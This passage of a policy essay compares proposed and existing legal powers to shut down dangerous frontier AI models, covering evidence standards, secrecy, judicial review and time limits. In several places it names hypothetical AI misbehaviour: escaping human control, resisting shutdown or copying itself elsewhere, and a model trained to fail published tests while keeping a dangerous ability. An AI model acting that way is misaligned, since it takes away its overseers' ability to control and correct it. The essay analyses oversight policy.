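The FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene before any harm occurs if the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with harm above the usual threshold. The danger would also have to come from one of three sources: help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. This list gives developers better notice than the phrase "serious and immediate danger" does, but it leaves gaps. For example, a model that talked people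 into a bank run might cause $1 billion in damage without committing any of the listed crimes.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that might cause a disaster in ten years arguably presents a risk today, so the Secretary could call almost any catastrophic risk imminent. Drafters could avoid this by requiring the harm itself to be imminent, as the EPA's test for emergency suspensions does.

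California's recommendations set the highest standard of evidence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The official with two intrusions might not have such evidence, since unrelated attackers could have used the same commands. She would need more, such as the model's own logs.

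Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but sets no condition for this beyond the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A provider that read only the article might therefore think the harsher measures were easier to justify. However, a court would probably demand at least as much evidence for a recall, since EU law requires proportionality and, after *Pfizer*, a scientific assessment.

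### What the company would learn, and when

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights set out in the EU's general law on product safety enforcement. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the provider at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The Commission may also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Such an option might have helped AMVAC, because the EPA rejected some of the company's promises about its herbicide as unenforceable.

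The Kill Switch Act would give companies much less protection. The Secretary would have to report his determination to Congress, with no deadline, but would not have to warn the company or give it a statement of reasons. The company would have 48 hours to ask him to reconsider, possibly without knowing what it had to rebut. If it sued, American courts would probably still expect some explanation, as *State Farm* suggests, but its model might have been offline for weeks by then.

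The Kill Switch Act would give a company that defied an emergency order more procedural protection than one that obeyed, because the Secretary could fine it up to $20 million a day only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which equals the maximum American fine for 30 days of defiance. Neither fine is certain to secure obedience. In the earlier example, a suspension cost the company and its customers $30 million a day. If the company bore more than two-thirds of that loss, paying the American fine would be cheaper than switching the model off. If it kept the model running, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue.

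The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the fullest set of duties in any of the American bills. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, every order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and what the company must do to have it lifted. The Secretary of Commerce would give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the risk was too imminent. That exception could apply to every order, because the Secretary can use the power only when a risk is imminent. A better exception would require the Secretary to explain why the company couldn't fix the particular problem in time.

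California would make the developer responsible for containing the danger. As Al Bayan describes the report, the state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't. Companies would prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, and independent testers would check that a model couldn't resist the shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Having the company act first is sensible in the six-hour case, where its engineers knew most and could act fastest. The state should still record what it asked the company to do.

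The proposals also differ on how an official should choose a measure. California's officials would have to use the least restrictive one that removes the threat, with a complete shutdown as a last resort. Under the Kill Switch Act, an order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy of such incident". The options include blocking particular accounts, stopping the model from answering requests and shutting it down. The Secretary may start with any of them, although Anadolu Agency presents them as a graduated response in which a company might first have to limit access. The bill also requires the order to be proportionate to the incident, which may already be over. If a model caused $200 million in damage through a flaw that its developer repaired the next morning, the incident would be serious but the remaining danger might be slight. Under California's test, the official would have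 to base the measure on the remaining danger.

The table compares the EU law with the three American proposals that would let officials act before a judge does.

| | EU AI Act | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Systemic risk, or a breach of the provider's duties | A listed incident outside testing | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control |
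| Decider | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| Standard of evidence | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation; none stated for recall | None stated beyond "determines" | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Compelling evidence |
| Written reasons | Exact grounds, to the provider | To Congress; no duty to the company | To the company and Congress | Unclear |
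| Prior notice | At least ten working days, unless urgent | None | Yes, with a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | The developer has the first chance to act |
| Graduated measures | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, proportionate to the incident | Restriction or suspension | Least restrictive measure |
| Review | EU courts | The same Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Fast administrative hearing, then federal courts | A court, which can pause the order |
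| End | None stated | None stated | 45 days, or 90 for a final order; renewable | When the imminent danger has passed |

The Kill Switch Act has the weakest review, since the Secretary who issued the order would be the first to reconsider it. If he didn't answer the company's petition within five days, it would fail automatically, so he could defeat a good argument by ignoring it. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify his order at a fast hearing, and the appeals court would have to expedite any later appeal.

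### A judge before the order or after it

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would let an attorney general ask a court to block a model that a licensed private verifier had found too dangerous to release, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Their FRONTIER Act, a month later, would instead let the Secretary act first and the company sue afterwards. Anthropic's AEGIS draft would have a judge decide before the government acts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government intervene when existing standards have not kept up with a threat, subject to prompt judicial review.

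The case for a later judge rests mainly on speed, and the earlier suspension example can show how much speed is worth. There, if the official acts alone, mistaken orders cost an average of $60 million over the ten days before a full hearing (one order in five is mistaken, at $30 million a day). Now suppose a judge has to approve the order first, which takes 12 hours, and that she stops half of the mistaken orders and none of the sound ones. She saves $30 million. But the model keeps running for those 12 hours, a twentieth of the ten days, so the expected loss from the delay is

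1/20 × chance of disaster within ten days × $100 billion.

Waiting for the judge is worthwhile only if the chance is below 0.6 percent, where the two costs are equal. The delay costs $10 million if the chance is 0.2 percent and $50 million if it is 1 percent.

A judge who hears only the agency at midnight would probably catch fewer than half the mistakes. If she caught one in ten, she would save $6 million, and waiting for her would make sense only if the chance of disaster were below 0.12 percent. A judge who hears from the company three days later may do more good than one who approves the order in advance without hearing the company's side.

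This suggests a third arrangement, in which the official may act at once but must take the case to a judge within three days, with the company present. If the judge catches half of the mistaken orders at that hearing, those last three days and the rest last ten. The average cost of a mistaken order falls to $39 million, and the public doesn't have to wait for protection. On these numbers, this arrangement is always better than letting the official act alone for ten days. It is also better than asking a judge first, unless the danger is low and the judge would be nearly as accurate ruling at midnight as after hearing both sides.

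In the American proposals that let officials act first, a judge reviews an order only if the company challenges it. A company may decide not to sue an agency that will examine its next model, and a badly reasoned order would then stand. If officials had to ask a court to confirm each order, a judge would review all of them, even when the company was afraid to object.

A judge who refuses to approve a shutdown order, or lifts one, will get the blame if a disaster follows, while few people will notice if she keeps a safe model offline. She may therefore defer too much at either stage. Requiring her to give reasons would help somewhat, as would having an independent engineer explain the logs to her.

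Requiring a judge's approval first protects companies better from officials who abuse the power. If an official can shut down a model immediately, she can threaten to do so, and the company may give in to a demand that has nothing to do with safety. Her threat is less credible if she must first swear to her evidence in court. The three-day arrangement protects companies less well, because even a three-day shutdown can ruin a product launch. A statute could reduce this risk by barring orders based on a company's politics or the opinions its model expresses, and by making the government compensate companies for orders issued in bad faith.

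The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any order that bypassed the procedure. This matters because limits on a new power achieve little if the government can use an older law with fewer limits. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports, for example, that the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models the month before the Kill Switch Act appeared. Officials could still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for their order, such as foreign espionage. Courts would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

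The opposite danger is capture, in which officials become too close to the companies they supervise. A captured agency would probably fail to issue orders that it should. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand or allowing review afterward does little about this, because a judge can't rule on an order that doesn't exist. Requiring approval first may even make the problem worse, since a sympathetic official could justify inaction by saying she didn't think she'd win. The FRONTIER Act has a partial remedy, which would require an independent verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary also had to answer each referral in writing, Congress could see how often he had declined to act and why. The remedy depends on the verifiers' independence, which is doubtful because the developers would hire them.

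### Objections from both sides

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse the Kill Switch Act than to stop a cyberattack with it. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports his view that a government order would rarely be quick enough to help. He seems right that officials in Washington would often be slower than a company's engineers. But the bill would also require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, and engineers could do so without waiting for an order. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies have this ability.

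Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. This worry applies more to a long list of safety standards than to a working off switch, since a company can hardly treat a switch as a complete safety program. His concern about abuse is more convincing. A 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because people feared for free speech, and a power to shut down a system that millions of people use for information deserves similar suspicion. As the Kill Switch Act is drafted, a Secretary who disliked a model's answers could look for an unintended goal and cite it to justify an order. The Act would be easier to defend if its trigger required a serious danger and its orders had to state reasons.

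His remaining objection is that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so restrictions could put American developers at a disadvantage. The bill doesn't exempt foreign companies, and one that earned $500 million a year from a hosted model could fall within its definitions. But an order would be hard to enforce against a company with no American staff or servers. Before stopping an American model, an official should therefore consider whether its users would move to a foreign one that she can't stop.

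Critics of AEGIS think it would restrain the government too much, and some told Tech Times UK that the draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. That isn't quite fair, because the threshold concerns the harm a model threatens to cause, and the government wouldn't have to wait for anyone to die. But the criticism is reasonable for dangers below the threshold. The emergency power wouldn't cover a model that seemed likely to kill 20 people, and the draft would also override some state safety rules. Anthropic could answer that ordinary criminal and product liability law still applies to smaller disasters. Those laws mostly operate after people have been hurt, so a milder power, such as restricting one dangerous ability, would help with harms too small to justify a shutdown.

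A related objection is that the company that wrote the draft would be subject to it. Whatever its motives, a developer benefits from a strict trigger and a requirement that a judge approve each order. This is a reason to examine each clause closely, but it doesn't show that the clauses are wrong, and small companies and civil libertarians might want the same protections. Anthropic's position may also be changing. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include independent tests and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

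Some critics think no emergency power would be enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei's outline by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". If such a system could prevent its own shutdown, an order to switch it off would come too late. The California report acknowledges a milder version of this problem, which is that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. But a permanent ban would have to be justified largely by a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet, while an emergency order needs only evidence about one model, and the developer can inspect and dispute that evidence.

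## When the criteria or the evidence must stay secret

The official's order after the two intrusions relies on a sequence of commands that appears in both power companies' logs. The AI company can't properly dispute this evidence until it sees the commands. But anyone who has them could attack the other operators whose systems have the same flaw, and those operators need 30 days to repair it. The official therefore has a good reason to leave the commands out of the published order.

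Suppose a regulator refuses to disclose either her evidence that a model is too dangerous or her rule for what counts as too dangerous. For example, her agency might stop any model that succeeds in at least 5 percent of its simulated attacks, but never tell developers about this limit. Governments tend to defend both kinds of secrecy by appealing to national security, but a secret rule is much harder to justify than secret evidence.

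### Why a secret rule is worse than secret evidence

A company can't design its model to stay below a limit it doesn't know, and a hearing won't help much either. The company might show that its model succeeds only 3 percent of the time and still lose because the limit was 2 percent. Its competitors don't know the limit either, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether the official applied the same one to all of them.

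Secrecy also lets mistakes in a rule last. In 2006, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began letting the government collect the phone records of millions of Americans under a statute covering records "relevant" to an investigation. Anyone could read the statute, but few people knew how broadly the court had interpreted "relevant" until Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court heard arguments from both sides and rejected that interpretation.

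Secret evidence does less damage if the rule is public. If the official publishes the 5 percent limit and reports that the model scored 20 percent, the company knows what she claims. It can run its own tests and argue that she used the wrong version, even if it never sees her transcripts.

The case for secret evidence is also unusually strong in AI, because publishing a finding may show attackers what to do, whereas a report on an airliner crash seldom helps anyone cause another. How long secrecy is justified depends on how long the danger lasts. Commands that exploit a flaw will be of little use to attackers once operators have repaired it, but a recipe for a nerve agent stays dangerous indefinitely.

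An official seldom has good reason to hide such evidence from the developer. In a terrorism case, the state fears that the suspect will misuse what he learns. An AI developer usually has the model's logs already, and it needs the finding to repair the model. Exceptions include the plans of power companies' networks and a spy's report that a foreign government has stolen the weights. Otherwise, the official should keep the details of an attack from the public but share them with the developer's engineers.

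The agency can publish the limit and some sample tasks but keep the actual test tasks secret, as schools do with exams. This addresses one argument for secret rules, which is that a developer could train its model to fail a published test while keeping the dangerous ability. The published grid test described earlier has this weakness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched a program in July 2026 that evaluates models on "sequestered data", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Suppose the limit is 10 successes in 200 secret tasks. A company whose model succeeds 3 percent of the time on tasks of the same difficulty could plan a launch knowing that the model has about an 8 percent chance of reaching the limit.

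Another argument for secrecy is that a published limit might reveal how strong an attack the country's defenses can withstand. Officials could address this by publishing a somewhat lower limit, though they would then have to review a few more models.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government has kept both criteria and evidence secret. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its own model scored.

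The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners". The order disclaims mandatory licensing and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. In Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath points out that the order sets no length for the partners' early access and no date for public release. In principle, the government and a developer could keep a model from the public indefinitely.

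The order doesn't classify the framework, but the White House declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". People briefed on the framework described parts of it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models and limits access by the developer's own employees during the review.

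A second report in September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), added that the White House hadn't let companies scan or photograph the document, so they were relying on memory. One source summarized the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

The order doesn't explain why the benchmarks must be classified, but its stated aims include protecting government networks and preventing adversaries from stealing American technology, and the test tasks could plausibly help an attacker. Semafor's *View* adds that a government with a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities would want to keep it private. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the sensitive details the government collects could attract attackers,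 which is a reason to restrict access to those details.

These reasons support keeping test tasks and results secret. They support a secret threshold less strongly, and barely support withholding a framework that the government doesn't claim is classified. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that it was unclear whether the framework was withheld for national security, to avoid outside input, or for some other reason.

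The government can also argue that the framework is voluntary. A company that can refuse without penalty has less need of published rules than one facing an order. But refusal may bring a penalty. In June 2026, soon after the government used export controls against Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited about two weeks for permission to release it widely. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. Nobody outside the discussions knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Still, a company that reasonably fears losing its product has to treat the framework's terms as rules, so it needs to be able to read them.

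### What the critics want published

Heath worries most that secrecy may suit the companies the framework covers. The largest developers helped design the framework, and they may prefer private access to officials over public rules that would also help their competitors. If so, the companies best placed to challenge the secrecy have the least reason to do so. Heath concedes that the order may end up having no effect, and his account of the companies' motives is partly conjecture.

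The early effects on outsiders fit his account. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published.

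In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner worries more about political abuse. He imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee, without anyone outside knowing. He offers no evidence that this has happened, though secrecy would make such evidence hard to find. Conner works for a progressive think tank and distrusts this administration in particular, yet he accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

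De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review powerful models before release and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she notes that US export controls have combined public rules with secret methods for decades. Officials published limits on the length of encryption keys and the performance of computer hardware so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept their methods of assessment classified. An AI agency could likewise publish the amount of computing power or the kinds of ability that trigger a review, and keep its detailed attack tests secret.

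The comparison shows that a state can protect its methods without hiding its thresholds. It is less helpful for deciding what to publish, because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key but has to test a model to discover its abilities. De Mooy would use computing power only as a rough screen and add tests for dangerous abilities, in which case the agency should publish a threshold for those tests too. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order with the practice of the EU, which already publishes its criteria for classifying models.

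De Mooy also proposes that each review end in one of five published outcomes, from release to restriction under a named law, with written reasons. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. About 100 organizations have early access to models, but officials haven't published how they chose them. De Mooy wants public criteria for early access too. This would be an easy reform, since publishing who qualifies wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

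### What courts have required

Courts have dealt with secret evidence for longer than AI regulators have. *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) concerned a company owned by two Chinese citizens that had bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The committee, which screens foreign purchases for the government, objected, and President Obama ordered the company to sell. Ralls had answered the committee's questions but never learned what the committee was worried about.

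The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a constitutional right to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to rebut it. The government could withhold the classified evidence. A statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure. An AI company could make the same constitutional argument even though Executive Order 14409 itself creates no rights. The company would first have to show that the government had taken something from it, which is difficult if it agreed to everything.

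*Ralls* offers little protection if officials classify the whole case. The benchmark under the order is classified, so the scores may be too. The company might then receive a nearly empty file.

European courts have gone further. In 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without giving him reasons. After he won his first case in 2008, the EU sent him a short summary of reasons but kept his assets frozen. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the reasons had to be specific enough for him to answer, and that the authorities had to support at least one of them with evidence.

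One allegation was that Kadi's firms in Albania had passed money to extremists. The court found it too vague because it didn't name the firms or the extremists or say when this had happened. Other allegations were specific enough, but the EU hadn't backed them with evidence after he denied them. If security prevents disclosure, the judges examine the secret material themselves. If they think the secrecy is unjustified and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, they decide the case without it, which gives officials a reason to withhold only what they must.

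The allegation "Your model has helped criminals attack infrastructure" would fail this test for much the same reasons as the Albanian allegation. The official could instead write that someone probably used a named version of the model to enter two power companies' systems on two stated dates. The company could then search its records for those dates without the official having revealed any commands.

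After September 11, the United Kingdom detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, relying partly on evidence they couldn't see. Special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance, read this evidence and argued on the suspects' behalf, but normally couldn't discuss the case with them after reading it. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this arrangement is fair only if the detainee knows enough to give his advocate useful instructions. A detainee who knows he is accused of attending a training camp at a stated place and time can offer an alibi. Two of the detainees knew they were accused of raising money, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret, so they couldn't rebut the decisive allegation. The court found a violation in the cases of four detainees, including these two.

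A company that loses a product has a weaker claim than these men, who had lost their liberty. But in 2010 the English Court of Appeal applied the same principle to financial restrictions on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, so the protection isn't limited to people in detention. American courts have no general system of special advocates, although the surveillance court can appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. Congress would probably have to create such a system for AI.

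A special advocate in an AI case would need technical help. She might read a log entry that any of the company's engineers would recognize as a routine test, and not be allowed to ask them about it. The judge could let her send them written questions that reveal nothing secret, and could appoint an independent engineer with security clearance to help her.

### Who should receive what, and when

An official can publish some of the material and withhold the rest. The table shows a graded scheme for the order after the two intrusions, assuming that the company can have a hearing within five days.

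| Recipient | What it receives | When | What officials may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The abilities covered, the limits, who decides and by what deadline | Before the rules apply | Test tasks |
| Public | The model, the legal basis, the danger in general terms and the expiry date | With the order | The commands |
| Public | The findings in full | Once operators have repaired the flaw | Anything still dangerous |
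| Developer | The version, the dates of the intrusions, the test conditions and scores, and what would lift the order | With the order | The commands, for one day |
| Developer | The commands, for named engineers only, and a summary of anything still secret | Within a day | Intelligence sources and the power companies' network plans |
| Court | The complete file, with a reason for each passage withheld from the developer | Before the hearing | Nothing |
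| Legislative committee | The order, and the complete file if it asks | Within two days | Names of intelligence sources |
| Legislative committee | A list of all reviews, including those that ended without action | Every three months | Names of intelligence sources |

The quarterly list lets the committee see whether the agency restricts one company's models while repeatedly clearing another's with similar scores. De Mooy would also give the public annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. She argues that classification should cover technical findings, but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end its authority unless lawmakers renewed it.

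Small developers may have no engineers with security clearance. If the agency shares evidence only with cleared staff, only the largest companies will be able to defend themselves. The agency should therefore offer a secure reading room and temporary clearances, and provide a special advocate if it can't clear anyone in time.

The scheme is harder to apply when even a summary would do harm. Suppose the decisive evidence is a spy's report that a foreign government has hidden a backdoor in the model, and any hint of it would expose the spy. Under the reasoning in *A and Others*, the official can't rely on this evidence if the company has no way to answer it. Under *Ralls*, she could rely on it as long as she disclosed whatever was unclassified. A reasonable compromise would let the order stand for a few days on evidence that only the judge and the special advocate have seen. To keep it in force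 longer, the official would have to give the company a usable summary or find other evidence, such as by having engineers look for the backdoor. This might sometimes force her to let a dangerous model return, but without such a limit, a company could permanently lose its main product because of an accusation it was never told about.

### How over-classification shows itself

Officials can use secrecy to hide their own mistakes. After a US Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that the report would reveal secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. In 2000, a victim's daughter found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment. A later court refused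 to find that the Air Force had deceived the judges, because even minor details about the aircraft might have seemed sensitive at the time. Judges can reduce the risk of officials hiding mistakes by reading the document before they rule on a secrecy claim.

The leaked definition of a covered model probably did not need to be secret, because an attacker would learn nothing from the phrases "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks". Semafor suggests that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody really knows how to certify a model as safe. If that is right, secrecy mainly conceals how unfinished the criteria are, and publishing them would let outside experts help improve them.

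Another sign is that officials stop publishing material they used to publish. The federal center that tests AI models no longer makes its reports public, and in August Congress began asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A new danger could justify withholding some reports, but it would hardly explain withholding all of them. The center has also lost staff and has no permanent leader, so secrecy may not fully explain the change. It later joined the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents during training and testing, as ExecutiveGov reports, so agencies that work with classified tests can evidently still publish general guidance.

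Secrecy is also suspect when the people most likely to misuse a fact already have it, or when officials share it with favored companies but not their competitors. President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred officials from classifying information to hide errors, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Such bans are hard to enforce because the official who breaks one also controls the evidence of the violation.

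An AI agency could make enforcement easier by requiring each withheld passage to come with a sentence explaining what an attacker could do with it. An independent engineer could then check a random sample. If she found that 15 of 50 passages were harmless, the committee could be 95 percent confident that the agency had no good reason to withhold between about 18 and 45 percent of all withheld passages. It could then order a review of the rest, starting with those whose explanation says only that the material is "sensitive".

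## Keeping emergency measures temporary

The official's order against the model comes up for review after 14 days. Suppose half the power companies have repaired the flaw by then, nobody has attacked a grid since, and her engineers still can't say whether the model took part in the intrusions. She will be tempted to extend the order, because people will blame her if she lifts it and an attack follows, while she loses nothing by extending it unnecessarily.

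Other officials have faced this temptation after wars, epidemics and natural disasters, and researchers have begun to measure how governments use emergency powers and how long they keep them.

### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, up from roughly seven in ten at the end of the Second World War, according to *Contracting for Catastrophe*. In *Emergencies*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt asked whether such provisions save lives. They studied natural disasters because governments don't cause events such as earthquakes. Their data cover 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations, each of one country in a year when disasters affected at least one in a thousand of its people.

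They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the advantages an emergency gives the executive, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. They used a regression to compare deaths in countries with different scores, allowing for the number of people affected, population, income, form of government, region and deaths in the previous year.

Bjørnskov and Voigt found more deaths where the executive had more powers, although one might expect such powers to help a government rescue people. In their main estimate, a rise in the score from 0 to 1 is associated with about 2.2 times as many deaths (an increase of 0.807 in the natural logarithm), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.3 to 4 times. When they examined the powers separately, only the power to suspend rights was clearly associated with deaths, which were nearly 70 percent higher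 where the executive had that power.

They think some governments use disasters as a pretext. An executive that can silence its critics may use the emergency to protect itself, and wide discretion may also hinder private relief efforts. As evidence, they report that countries whose constitutions scored higher had more conflict and, after large disasters, more regulation and government spending.

The effect is strikingly large, but its cause is uncertain, because the pattern was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers cost lives, the extra deaths should occur mainly where governments had activated them. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that a government can act as if an emergency were in force without declaring one, and that their estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise. Another possible explanation is that badly run countries tend to write permissive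 constitutions. They found almost no correlation between a country's exposure to disasters and its score, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out other differences, such as corruption. The number of people affected is also an imperfect measure of severity, since a botched evacuation can raise it.

The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that more emergency power saves more lives, but weaker evidence that it causes deaths. An order to stop a model doesn't censor newspapers, but an official would face the same temptation if she could gain something besides safety from it, such as free use of the company's models or a change in how they answer political questions. A statute can reduce that temptation by letting her restrict the model but forbidding her to bargain over anything else.

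### Emergencies during COVID-19

By May 10, 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared an emergency over COVID-19. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) counted arrests of journalists, new limits on reporting and similar measures, and concluded that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Some governments avoided the emergency rules altogether, as in Argentina, where the president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency.

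Serbia's constitution required parliament to confirm a state of emergency. Four days before declaring one, the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, and then argued that parliament couldn't meet. A requirement that legislators approve a measure does little to constrain a government if the measure stays in force when they don't vote.

Two studies count against the idea that governments had to choose between legality and saving lives, though neither shows that a particular lockdown failed. Maerz and colleagues (2020), cited in *Emergencies*, compared countries' violations of democratic standards with their public health results and concluded that violations in the name of saving lives "lack empirical merit". Such comparisons depend on how researchers count deaths. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* used excess deaths, which include deaths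 never recorded as COVID-19, and found fewer in countries with better democratic institutions. It suggests that earlier studies favored autocracies mainly because they relied on recorded deaths.

Declarations of emergency can also violate the constitution. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules, but so were governments that needed a second legislative chamber's approval. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more likely in democracies and in countries with a better rule of law. However, a study reviewed in *COVID-19 and democracy* found less risk of democratic decline where the rule of law was stronger.

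These findings can both be true. Detailed rules give a government more rules to break, and a government can skip a required vote without dismantling democracy. For AI, the findings suggest that making the order lapse automatically is more useful than adding another approval. The company and its cloud providers can check the expiry date themselves, and after that date they can turn the model back on without anyone's permission.

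### The National Emergencies Act

In the 1970s, US Senator Frank Church compared emergency powers to "a loaded gun" that any president might fire, according to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control these powers. Under the Act, an emergency declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber of Congress is supposed to consider ending it every six months.

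In practice, renewal became routine. In November 1979, President Carter declared an emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the declaration more than four decades later. More than 40 declarations remained in force in 2025.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress couldn't use this kind of power, so it now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019, Congress twice voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Through 2025, the only emergency Congress had ended by resolution was the one over COVID-19, in April 2023, about a month before President Biden planned to end it himself.

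A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress voted to extend them, the president would need a majority in both chambers. The bills that The New Republic describes would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many of these powers "near-blank checks" in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). They also want judges to review the powers without deference. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that they favor short expiry periods and congressional approval.

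Many of the long-running emergencies support sanctions that Congress wants to keep, which may explain why legislators tolerate them. But this also shows that the sanctions are ordinary policies under an emergency label. Congress could debate them and put them in a statute instead.

### What American states changed

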